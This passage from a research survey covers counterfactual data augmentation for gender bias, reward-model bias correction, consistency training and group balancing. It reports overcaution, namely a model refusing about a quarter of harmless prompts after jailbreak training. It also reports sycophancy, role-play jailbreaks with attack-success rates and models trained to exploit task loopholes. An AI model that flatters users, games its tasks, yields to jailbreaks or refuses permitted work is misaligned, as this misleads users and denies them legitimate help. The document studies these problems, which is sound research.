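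Languages with grammatical gender need more changes. In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) has to become "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this in four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence to find which words depend on which.
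2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Use a probability model of grammatical agreement to work out which other words must change.
4. Write those words in their new forms.

The method produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with 86% and 84% for simple agreement rules. It had trouble with nouns joined by "and". In a Spanish sentence about a man who is an engineer and a writer, it could make the word for "engineer" feminine but leave the word for "writer" masculine.

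Stereotyping was measured by comparing how likely a language model was to begin a sentence with "El ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) and with "La ingeniera buena" (the good female engineer). The comparisons covered many nouns and four adjectives. Across four languages, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduced the measured bias by a factor of 2.5 on average without making the model's output less grammatical.

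Names are harder to swap because they signal more than gender. If a program leaves "Laura" unchanged, the model can still infer that the text is about a woman. A common solution pairs male and female first names that are about equally frequent and equally tied to one gender in American records, but this ignores ethnicity and class. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) gives the example of a biography of a Ukrainian beauty queen whose name appears as both Christina and Kristina. The swap replaced the two spellings with Joe and Gilbert, so the text seemed to describe two men, and it still said Gilbert was from Zaporizhzhya. If a model treats the two versions differently, the cause could be either the gender or the apparent nationality.

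The same biography also contains a factual error that better grammar cannot fix. After the swap, "he" had won Miss Earth. ChatGPT changed the title to "Mr. Earth", which reads better but is still false. Such errors may not matter when the model only has to predict an occupation, but they matter more when it learns facts from the text. Tokpo and Calders advise caution wherever accuracy is essential.

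Sometimes the correct answer depends on sex. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a model may be right to use demographic information. For this reason, the medical test set MedPerturb leaves out questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer. CDA would copy the original answer to the sex-swapped version of such a question, which would teach the model something false.

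### Counterfactuals written by models

A generator can take the rest of the sentence into account. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) begins with the mistakes of an existing word list. The list turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also lacked the pair "himself" and "herself", so some people changed gender halfway through a sentence.

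Training a better generator requires pairs of original and correctly swapped texts, but few existed. The researchers created such pairs by correcting the faulty swaps. One language model marked words that looked out of place, and another replaced them. A classifier then discarded texts that still seemed to describe the original gender. The researchers trained a generator on the remaining pairs, with an extra penalty whenever its output kept the original gender.

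They tested the result on Bias in Bios, a set of short professional biographies. A classifier predicted whether each biography belonged to someone in a mostly male or a mostly female occupation. They chose training data with a strong link between gender and occupation to make each method's effect easier to see. The equal-opportunity gap between men and women was 0.105 without CDA. The word list reduced it to 0.045 and the generator to 0.043. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the word list did better, with a gap of 0.021 against 0.039.

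The generator usually wrote more fluent text than a word list produced, but it made new kinds of mistakes. In one example, it changed a woman's bachelor's degree in nursing to a man's master's degree. Swapping words from a list would never raise someone's qualifications, and a classifier that predicts occupations could learn from such a change.

FairFlow, the 2024 system, also removes the need to write the word list by hand. The user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier finds other words that behave like them, and a neural network isolates the part of each word's numerical representation that carries gender. The system replaces that part with the average for the other gender and uses the new representation to find the matching word. The list contains sensible pairs such as "widow" and "man", but it also pairs "human" with "female" and "Jesus" with "Mary".

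| Training data for the biography classifier | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.133 | 91.2% |
| Swaps from a handmade list | 0.055 | 92.5% |
| Generator trained on those swaps | 0.051 | 92.6% |
| Generator trained on corrected swaps | 0.044 | 93.0% |
| Generator trained on corrected swaps from the automatic list | 0.057 | 92.8% |

The automatic list worked about as well as the handmade one, which could save work for languages or attributes that have no list. Accuracy rose because the test data had equal numbers of men and women in each class, so relying on gender led to errors. Tokpo and Calders saw that a generator trained on uncorrected swaps repeated the swaps' mistakes, but in this table it reduced the gap slightly more than the swaps did. In the 2023 experiments, a similar generator trained without the extra penalty left a gap of 0.162, worse than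 no CDA at all. It had changed the gender in only about half of the texts, compared with almost all in 2024. Awkward wording therefore seems to do less harm than failing to make the swap.

### Context-CDA

Word swapping can also reduce a language model's general performance, because the altered sentences differ from the text it was first trained on. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context-CDA, a method designed to prevent this. It first swaps the gendered words in a news corpus. A larger model, Llama-3-8B, then rewrites each swapped sentence with more context so that it reads like natural text.

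The smaller model that needs debiasing may find some of these sentences confusing. The researchers therefore measure its semantic entropy for each one, which is high when the model is unsure what a sentence means. They sample several rephrasings and put two in the same group if each implies the other. With *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on as the groups of meanings and |*C*| as their number, the entropy of a sentence *x* is

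$$SE(x)\approx-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_j\mid x)$$

If all rephrasings mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. Five equally likely meanings give log 5, or about 1.6. The method drops the 30% of sentences with the highest entropy and trains on the rest. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove complex but valuable examples. It might also remove sentences that have high entropy because they go against a stereotype the model has learned.

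They tested the method on two benchmarks. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one, and CrowS-Pairs makes a similar comparison with other sentence pairs. A score of 50 on either benchmark means no overall preference. StereoSet also gives a language score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

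| Model and training | StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs bias (ideal 50) | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, ordinary CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over ordinary CDA is that it lowers the language score less. Ordinary CDA lowered BERT's score by 11.5 points, compared with 1.2 for Context-CDA. The additional reduction in bias was small, about one point on StereoSet for each model. Parihar and colleagues write that their method beats ordinary CDA on every bias measure, but on CrowS-Pairs, ordinary CDA brought GPT-2 closer to 50 than Context-CDA did.

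A bias score of 50 means little without the language score, because a model that chooses at random would also score 50. In the same comparison, a method that removes gender information from BERT's internal representations reached 49.16 on StereoSet. The resulting model's language score was 50.25, so it was barely better than chance at telling meaningful text from nonsense.

### Comparisons with other methods on larger models

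In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, two open models that are larger and newer than BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Their benchmark, StereoSet, covers gender, occupation, race and religion. Because no single word list would work for all four, they used StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences as the CDA data and tested on separate sentences. This gives CDA an advantage on StereoSet that it would not have with text from elsewhere.

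Among the alternatives, Self-Debias and CAFIE leave the model unchanged and adjust word probabilities during text generation. BiasEdit changes selected parameters. BiasUnlearn, the researchers' own method, trains the model to forget stereotypical sentences and keep anti-stereotypical ones, with a penalty for changes on unrelated text.

| Method | Mistral-7B: StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | Mistral-7B: change in language score | Llama3-8B: StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | Llama3-8B: change in language score |
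|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.19 | – | 67.69 | – |
| CDA | 47.56 | +1.69 | 55.18 | +4.32 |
| Self-Debias | 54.49 | −32.97 | 57.45 | −35.82 |
| CAFIE | 63.89 | −5.43 | 64.37 | −5.11 |
| BiasEdit | 45.93 | −13.56 | 45.20 | −26.07 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.92 | −1.42 | 51.71 | −0.40 |

CDA removed most of the measured bias and was the only method that did not lower the language score. The researchers see the increase in that score as a sign that the model had fitted StereoSet's style too closely, which is plausible given the training data.

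The results on CrowS-Pairs support their suspicion. For religion, CDA made Mistral-7B slightly more biased (71.43, up from 69.52), whereas BiasUnlearn brought the score down to 51.43 with training data from the same benchmark. Strangely, after CDA, Llama3-8B still preferred the stereotype in 69% of StereoSet's gender examples, but in only 40% of those in CrowS-Pairs. By these measures, the training corrected too little on StereoSet and too much on CrowS-Pairs.

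### From benchmarks to decisions about people

If gains do not carry over from one benchmark to another, they may not carry over to hiring either. The biography task is the closest of these tests to hiring, because software that searches for candidates also has to decide which occupation a person's record fits. CDA reduced the gap on that task by more than half in both sets of experiments by Tokpo and Calders. But they had chosen training data with an unusually strong link between gender and occupation, so the benefit on ordinary data could be smaller. In another test, the classifier had to predict from the facts of a human-rights case which group of European states the case was against. It had no gap before CDA and a gap of 0.03 after swaps from the handmade list, but the difference may be due to chance because there were only about 1,000 test cases.

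Context-CDA showed less bias than ordinary CDA on StereoSet, but this did not lead to fairer decisions on the biography task, where it only matched ordinary CDA for both BERT and GPT-2.

Real job applications also contain clues to gender that no word list covers. A CV may mention a women's football team or several years away from work to raise children. Swapping the name and pronouns leaves these clues in place, and a model can still use them to infer gender, much as the insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example overcharged people based on the colour of their cars. None of these experiments measured who would get an interview or a job, so the evidence doesn't show that CDA makes hiring fairer.

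### Comparing the swap with an irrelevant edit

One way to test such a decision for bias is to change the gender in an application, ask the model again and count how often the answer changes. Yang and colleagues show that this count can mislead, because language models also change their answers after edits that should not matter.

Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence of each original question instead changed the answer in 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and is not statistically significant. The first test alone could have led someone to report that gender affects one diagnosis in seven.

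Every swap changes the wording as well as the gender, so its effect includes the model's general sensitivity to wording. The remedy is to subtract an estimate of that sensitivity. For each prompt *p*, the researchers compute

$$\Delta = d(p,\ p_{\text{swap}})-d(p,\ p_{\text{paraphrase}})$$

where *d* measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers move. They then test whether the average of Δ is above zero. The paraphrase has to change about the same share of the words as the swap does. When paraphrases changed 5% of the words, one model gave a different answer to 6% of questions about whether a patient could manage at home. When they changed 60%, it did so for 14%.

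Asking the same question several times measures only the randomness in the model's sampling, so it is not enough as a control. On MedPerturb, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than this randomness, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In the full analysis, 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five concerned exaggerated, emotional language rather than gender.

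The method can still detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, the gender swap changed the smaller of two Llama models' answers in 87% of cases, far more than a paraphrase did. Two Qwen models also showed a real bias when deciding whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female shifted the score towards "nurse" by about half a unit of log-odds. This seldom changed the final answer because the scores typically varied by 15 to 20 units. For the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Such a shift would matter more for borderline candidates, or if an employer ranked people by score.

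Yang and colleagues also repeated DiscrimEval, an existing audit of high-stakes decisions, on two Llama models. It compares a white, 60-year-old man with people who differ from him in gender, race or age. None of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase, though some looked large, up to one unit of log-odds for Black people.

These results do not prove that the models are unbiased. The medical tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could miss a moderate effect. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict. Finally, the share of changed answers ignores direction. Suppose a paraphrase changes 140 of 1,000 hiring decisions, 70 in each direction, while making the applicants female turns 140 acceptances into rejections. The share is 14% in both cases, but only the second is discrimination. The researchers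 therefore recommend also estimating the average shift towards one answer, as they did for professors and nurses.

The same control would help in judging CDA. Suppose a gender swap changes 15% of a model's answers before training and 8% afterwards. If the share of answers changed by paraphrasing also fell, from 14% to 8%, the model has mostly become less sensitive to wording in general. This matters particularly for Context-CDA, whose training texts are reworded as well as swapped.

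## Counterfactual pairs for reward models and against flattery

Counterfactual pairs can also correct biases unrelated to social groups. In work on reward models, "bias" means any systematic error, such as scoring longer answers higher regardless of content.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a chat model by reinforcement learning. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person has marked as better. If the answers *R*₁ and *R*₂ have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers *R*₁ is

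$$P(R_1\succ R_2)=\sigma(s_1-s_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

### How approval becomes a bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained technical jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

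A reward model whose only information about the answers was whether they used jargon would fit the first figure by giving jargon a bonus of 0.18 points, since σ(0.18) ≈ 0.544. Even this small bonus would put the answer with jargon first in every pair that was otherwise equal. Training a chat model on these scores would then reward it for using jargon every time. Real reward models weigh many features at once, but they also favor jargon more than people do. When two answers differed mainly in jargon, the reward models preferred the one with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

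Flattery may arise in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence is observational, so it is often unclear whether the reward model, the reinforcement learning or their combination is responsible.

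### Putting the unwanted feature on the losing side

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features and made training data for each: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user).

1. Find a pair in the existing training data in which neither answer shows the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer so that it does.
3. Pair the rewritten answer with the original chosen one, and mark the chosen one as better.
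4. Fine-tune the reward model on these new pairs.

Suppose the rejected answer says that exercise helps with weight, and the rewritten version says that exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis". If the jargon makes the reward model score the rewritten version above the better answer, training on this pair reduces how much jargon raises the score. Training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes the model very little.

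The researchers tested the result on 100 questions per feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it again. Both versions were therefore rewrites, which serves the same purpose as the paraphrase control Yang and colleagues used for gender swaps. Three people compared each pair. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of the three people. The table shows how fine-tuning changed both, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

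| Feature | Generated pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

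On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Agreement with people clearly improves only for jargon and vagueness. The vagueness questions required expert knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, which makes that result less independent than the others.

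The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. The generated pairs still lowered both rates, because the feature always appears in the rejected answer. This trains a model to penalize the feature, whereas CDA for social bias makes an attribute uninformative.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. In the formula above, a tie means a probability of one half and therefore equal scores, so the model learns not to score an irrelevant answer higher for its bullet points. Another option is to check how much a model relies on style before correcting it. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone and measures how much its score lead over the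 rejected answer changes. If the lead disappears, the model probably preferred the answer for its style.

Agreement with human judges is also a questionable target when the goal is to reduce flattery. The judges picked the flattering version about half the time, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any preference they have for flattery.

### Effects on the chat model

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the reward models' scores but did not train a chat model on them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why this step matters. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. At the strongest penalty, its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training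 without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. According to the researchers, reward models favour confident answers and expressions of doubt use tokens, so the penalty encouraged the model to drop them.

As with a length penalty, training on generated pairs could move a bias to another feature instead of removing it, because the pairs weaken one preference and leave the others in place. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule this out. To do so, developers would have to train a chat model on the corrected reward and measure several features at once, along with correctness.

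Correcting a reward model's preference for length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, picked the correct answer less often when it was long.

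### Separating the user's opinion from the truth

Generated data can also train the chat model directly, without a reward model. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did this with Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models. Nearly all of these models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked about it neutrally, but they tended to accept it when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with it.

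The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as "'This movie is great' is positive sentiment". A template added an invented person who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the person's opinion, like gender in CDA, no longer predicted the answer.

They first removed every claim that the model misclassified when no opinion was attached. Training on such a claim cannot teach the model that the correct answer depends on whether the claim is true, and may teach it to answer at random. After fine-tuning, the models repeated users' views on questions without a correct answer 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also rejected false sums almost every time, though the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, began to agree with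 every false sum. It may have guessed the answers during filtering, which would have made the filter useless.

### Consistency training

Wei and colleagues needed datasets with known answers. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to a plain version of the prompt. The Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on both problems.

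Each example starts with a clean prompt *x* and a wrapped version *x′* that adds a cue. The cue might be a user's remark that they like answer A, or a role-play story around a harmful request. The model, with its original parameters θ₀, answers the clean prompt, and training makes that answer more likely after the wrapped one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big],\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

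This version, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), keeps the clean answer as a fixed target, whereas the penalty that Garg and colleagues used only pushes two scores together. A second version, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words.

For flattery, the wrapped prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, they were harmful requests surrounded by role-play, added text or a long list of harmless requests. The researchers kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. They trained a separate model for each problem. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

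| Training data | Test | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Did not follow the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Flattery | Accuracy without a cue | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Attack success, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
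| Jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The same procedure therefore helps with both problems, but much more with jailbreaks than with flattery. Gemini had little room to improve on flattery, and weaker models gained more, with Gemma 3 4B rising from 62.1% to 74.0% under BCT. After jailbreak training, however, the model declined about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Every jailbreak example had a refusal as its target, so the model may have learned to treat role-play itself as a reason to refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless look-alikes would help. They chose the settings that did best on a combined score, though milder settings led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts. The two tests of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so these figures are rough.

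Training the model on its own answers also avoids training it on outdated ones. Gemini's accuracy without a cue fell to 66.4% when the flattery data used answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But for jailbreaks, the new model answered more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers (87.5%) than after training on its own.

### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training copies whatever the model does without the cue, including its mistakes, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the answers given without the cue are themselves flawed. They fine-tuned open models to be sycophantic, then applied consistency training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 10.0 percentage points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT, though the effect of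 BCT varied so much between runs that its direction is uncertain. In models trained to exploit loopholes in their tasks, the same methods reduced the bad behaviour by about 50 percentage points. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery is a stable habit that survives changes to the prompt, while exploiting loopholes is more erratic and easier to disrupt.

### When the user is right

The method also assumes that someone has correctly decided which cues are irrelevant. This is fairly safe for jailbreaks, because a role-play story does not make instructions for a bomb acceptable. A user's opinion, however, can be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model alone is right with probability *a*, the user is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the user is right is

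$$\frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a)+a(1-r)}$$

If the model is right 70% of the time and the user 90%, the user is right in about 79% of their disagreements, and the model should adopt the user's answer. If the user is only guessing, that figure falls to 30%, and the model should keep its own answer. Wei and colleagues' data make the user's opinion uninformative by design, so a model trained on them learns a policy that suits users who guess.

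In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with BCT, ACT and two related methods on two small open models. All four methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. About 20% of the suggestions in the training data were correct, but the training target was the model's own earlier answer. For one of the models, that answer contradicted the correct suggestion in 144 of 239 cases, so training directly taught it to reject the correct suggestion in those cases.

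The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect.

Newer models show a similar trade-off without this training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt one from a source described as reliable. The suggested answer was correct in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. Opus 5 does much better on flattery alone, but it also ignores most good corrections. Instructions not to flatter the user lowered both rates.

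Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief still influenced their answers about as much, which suggests that approval-seeking is not the main cause. Models may give unsupported claims too much weight.

Tests of flattery should therefore include users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) takes 1,000 questions that a model first got wrong and adds a hesitant user who suggests the correct answer. After training with the paper's method, which rewards careful reasoning, a Qwen model accepted 79.6% of these corrections.

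Teaching a model when to follow a suggestion seems to require more than better target answers. Gupta and colleagues tried BCT with targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They cite 2026 work by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Those models still performed well when the suggestion was correct.

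## Generated examples for under-represented groups

Counterfactual pairs start from examples a developer already has, but a dataset with almost no blond men, or almost no repaid loans from a small group of applicants, may need new ones. In group balancing, the developer sorts the training data by combination of group and label, then uses a generator to add examples to the combinations that have too few.

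Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) would turn a picture of a blond woman into one of a blond man and leave the rest unchanged, whereas balancing generates a picture of a new person with a different face, pose and background. Balancing also adds no examples to groups that already have enough.

A developer could instead copy the rare examples or give them more weight. A hundred examples with ten times the weight count as much in the average loss as a thousand, but they are still a hundred different cases, and a large network can memorise them. Ma and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a perfect generator, balancing would have the same effect as reweighting, since both only change how much each cell counts. Generated examples can do better by filling gaps between the real ones, or by drawing on what a pretrained generator learned from other data.

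### How imbalance opens a gap

Ma and colleagues call the group that the imbalance harms B and the other group A. They call the cells A+, A−, B+ and B−, where the sign is the correct label. The classifier's input is a person's features *x*, without the group, and it predicts "positive" if at least half of the people with those features in the training distribution are positive.

One cause of an equal-opportunity gap is a difference in base rates. In the earlier loan example, 50% of the larger group would repay, which is odds of 1, and 20% of the smaller group, which is odds of 1/4. The odds ratio, OR, is therefore 4. To give B the same base rate as A, a trainer has to multiply the B+ examples by 4. Let ω_B(*x*) be B's share of the positives with features *x*. The positives at *x* then grow by a factor of 1 + (OR − 1)ω_B(*x*) while the negatives stay the same, so the log-odds of a positive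 label rise by

$$\log\big(1+(\mathrm{OR}-1)\,\omega_B(x)\big)$$

Where half of the repayers come from the smaller group, the odds of repayment rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Applicants with a 29% chance of repaying in the original data now have a 50% chance, and the classifier approves them.

Differences in group size can create a gap between groups even when their base rates are equal. Suppose that among people with certain features, 75% of group B would repay but only 35% of group A. If 90% of these people belong to group A, 39% of them would repay, so the classifier refuses them all. If half belong to each group, 55% would repay, so the classifier approves them all.

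### When full balancing helps

Full balancing brings every cell up to the size of the largest. Ma and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much this narrows the gap Δ:

$$\Delta_{\text{before}}-\Delta_{\text{after}}\ \ge\ K\Big[\log\big(1+(\mathrm{OR}-1)(\bar\omega_B+\kappa)\big)+c'\big(\alpha_1-\tfrac12\big)+\log\tfrac{1}{\rho_A}\Big]-C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The three terms in the large brackets are the gains from equalising base rates, group sizes and the overall numbers of positives and negatives. ω̄_B is B's share of all positives, and κ is how much larger B's share is among positives just on the "refuse" side of the line. α₁ is A's share of the data once the base rates are equal, and ρ_A is the odds of a positive label in A. The constant *c′* measures how strongly the group mix affects predictions near the line. *K* and *C* also depend on the data, and ε is the generator's error.

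The result requires several conditions:

- B has the lower base rate, neither base rate exceeds 50%, and A is still the larger group once the base rates are equal.
- The positives just on the "refuse" side come disproportionately from B. Otherwise moving the line could help A more and widen the gap.
- Raising B's share of the data makes a positive prediction more likely for people just on the "refuse" side.
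- Balancing with perfect data does not overshoot and leave A with the lower true positive rate.
- Enough positives lie close to the line for a shift to matter.

The generator's error is a weighted sum over the cells. Each cell's total variation distance between real and generated examples, ε_c, counts in proportion to the number of examples *m_c* generated for it:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_c \frac{m_c}{\text{size of the balanced dataset}}\;\varepsilon_c$$

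The cell with the fewest examples therefore gets the most weight, and the generator has usually learned least about that cell. The penalty in the theorem scales with the square root of the generator's error ε, so cutting ε from 0.04 to 0.01 only halves the penalty.

### An example with four cells

One of the paper's simulations starts from 9,000 examples.

| Cell | Real examples | Added by full balancing | Total |
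|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A− | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| B+ | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| B− | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Balancing raises the base rates from 40% in A and 25% in B to 50% in both. If the generator's error is 0.1 for A+ and 0.3 for B+, then ε = (1,000 × 0.1 + 2,000 × 0.3)/12,000 ≈ 0.058, and six sevenths of it comes from B+. By another of the paper's theorems, the ideal classifier for this generated mixture has an error rate at most 2ε, or about 12 percentage points, above the lowest possible when all four cells count equally.

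Equal cell sizes don't guarantee equal treatment, because the repayers in group A (A+) may have different features from those in group B (B+). If most of A's repayers have high incomes and most of B's do not, a single dividing line for both groups can correctly classify more of A's repayers than B's, however many examples each cell has. In that case, unequal cell sizes may be fairer than equal ones.

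Ma and colleagues therefore use a method called ACASA to search for the allocation. It starts with no added examples and tries changing one cell at a time, here in steps of one fifth of the largest cell (600 examples). For each option, it trains on part of the data and measures the gap and the accuracy on held-out real examples. It discards options that lose more than one percentage point of accuracy relative to no balancing, picks the remaining option with the smallest gap, and repeats until a step shrinks the gap by no more than 0.003. Before stopping, it checks nearby combinations that change several cells at once.

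The table gives averages over 200 runs, each tested on equal numbers of examples from every cell. SMOTE creates examples by interpolating between real neighbours in the same cell, and ADASYN is a variant of it.

| Method | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% |
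| ACASA, reweighting | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% |

Choosing where to add weight improved fairness more here than generating examples did. ACASA with plain reweighting left a smaller gap than full balancing with either kind of generated data, though its accuracy was about two points lower.

The theory does not fully explain these results. SMOTE's examples all lie on straight lines between real ones, so their total variation distance from the true distribution can be close to 1, which would make the guarantee uninformative. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and present SMOTE as a method that works in practice.

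When B+ had as few as 30 examples, the results of balancing became unstable. Without balancing, the gap first grew and then shrank as B+ got smaller, because the classifier began to miss positives in both groups. A small gap can therefore mean that a model performs about equally badly for all groups.

### Results on real records

The paper's test on real data uses COMPAS, a set of American criminal records, to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The groups are men (A) and women (B). The classifier uses six facts about each person, such as age and the number of earlier offences, but not sex or race. Over 100 random splits of the data, full balancing narrowed the gap between the sexes, whether it was done by reweighting, SMOTE or a small diffusion model. ACASA narrowed the gap further with all three methods, mostly in its first step. SMOTE and the diffusion model ended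 with similar gaps when the search limited the loss of accuracy.

The researchers then set a separate decision threshold for each sex to keep the gap within a fixed limit. At the same limit, ACASA gave better predictions than full balancing, which sometimes did worse than no balancing.

A "positive" here is someone who reoffends, so narrowing the gap can mean flagging more women as likely to reoffend. A higher true positive rate in lending means more loans for people who would repay them, but in criminal justice it may mean harsher treatment, and women who would not have reoffended could be flagged too. The records may also reflect uneven policing, as in Kusner and colleagues' example.

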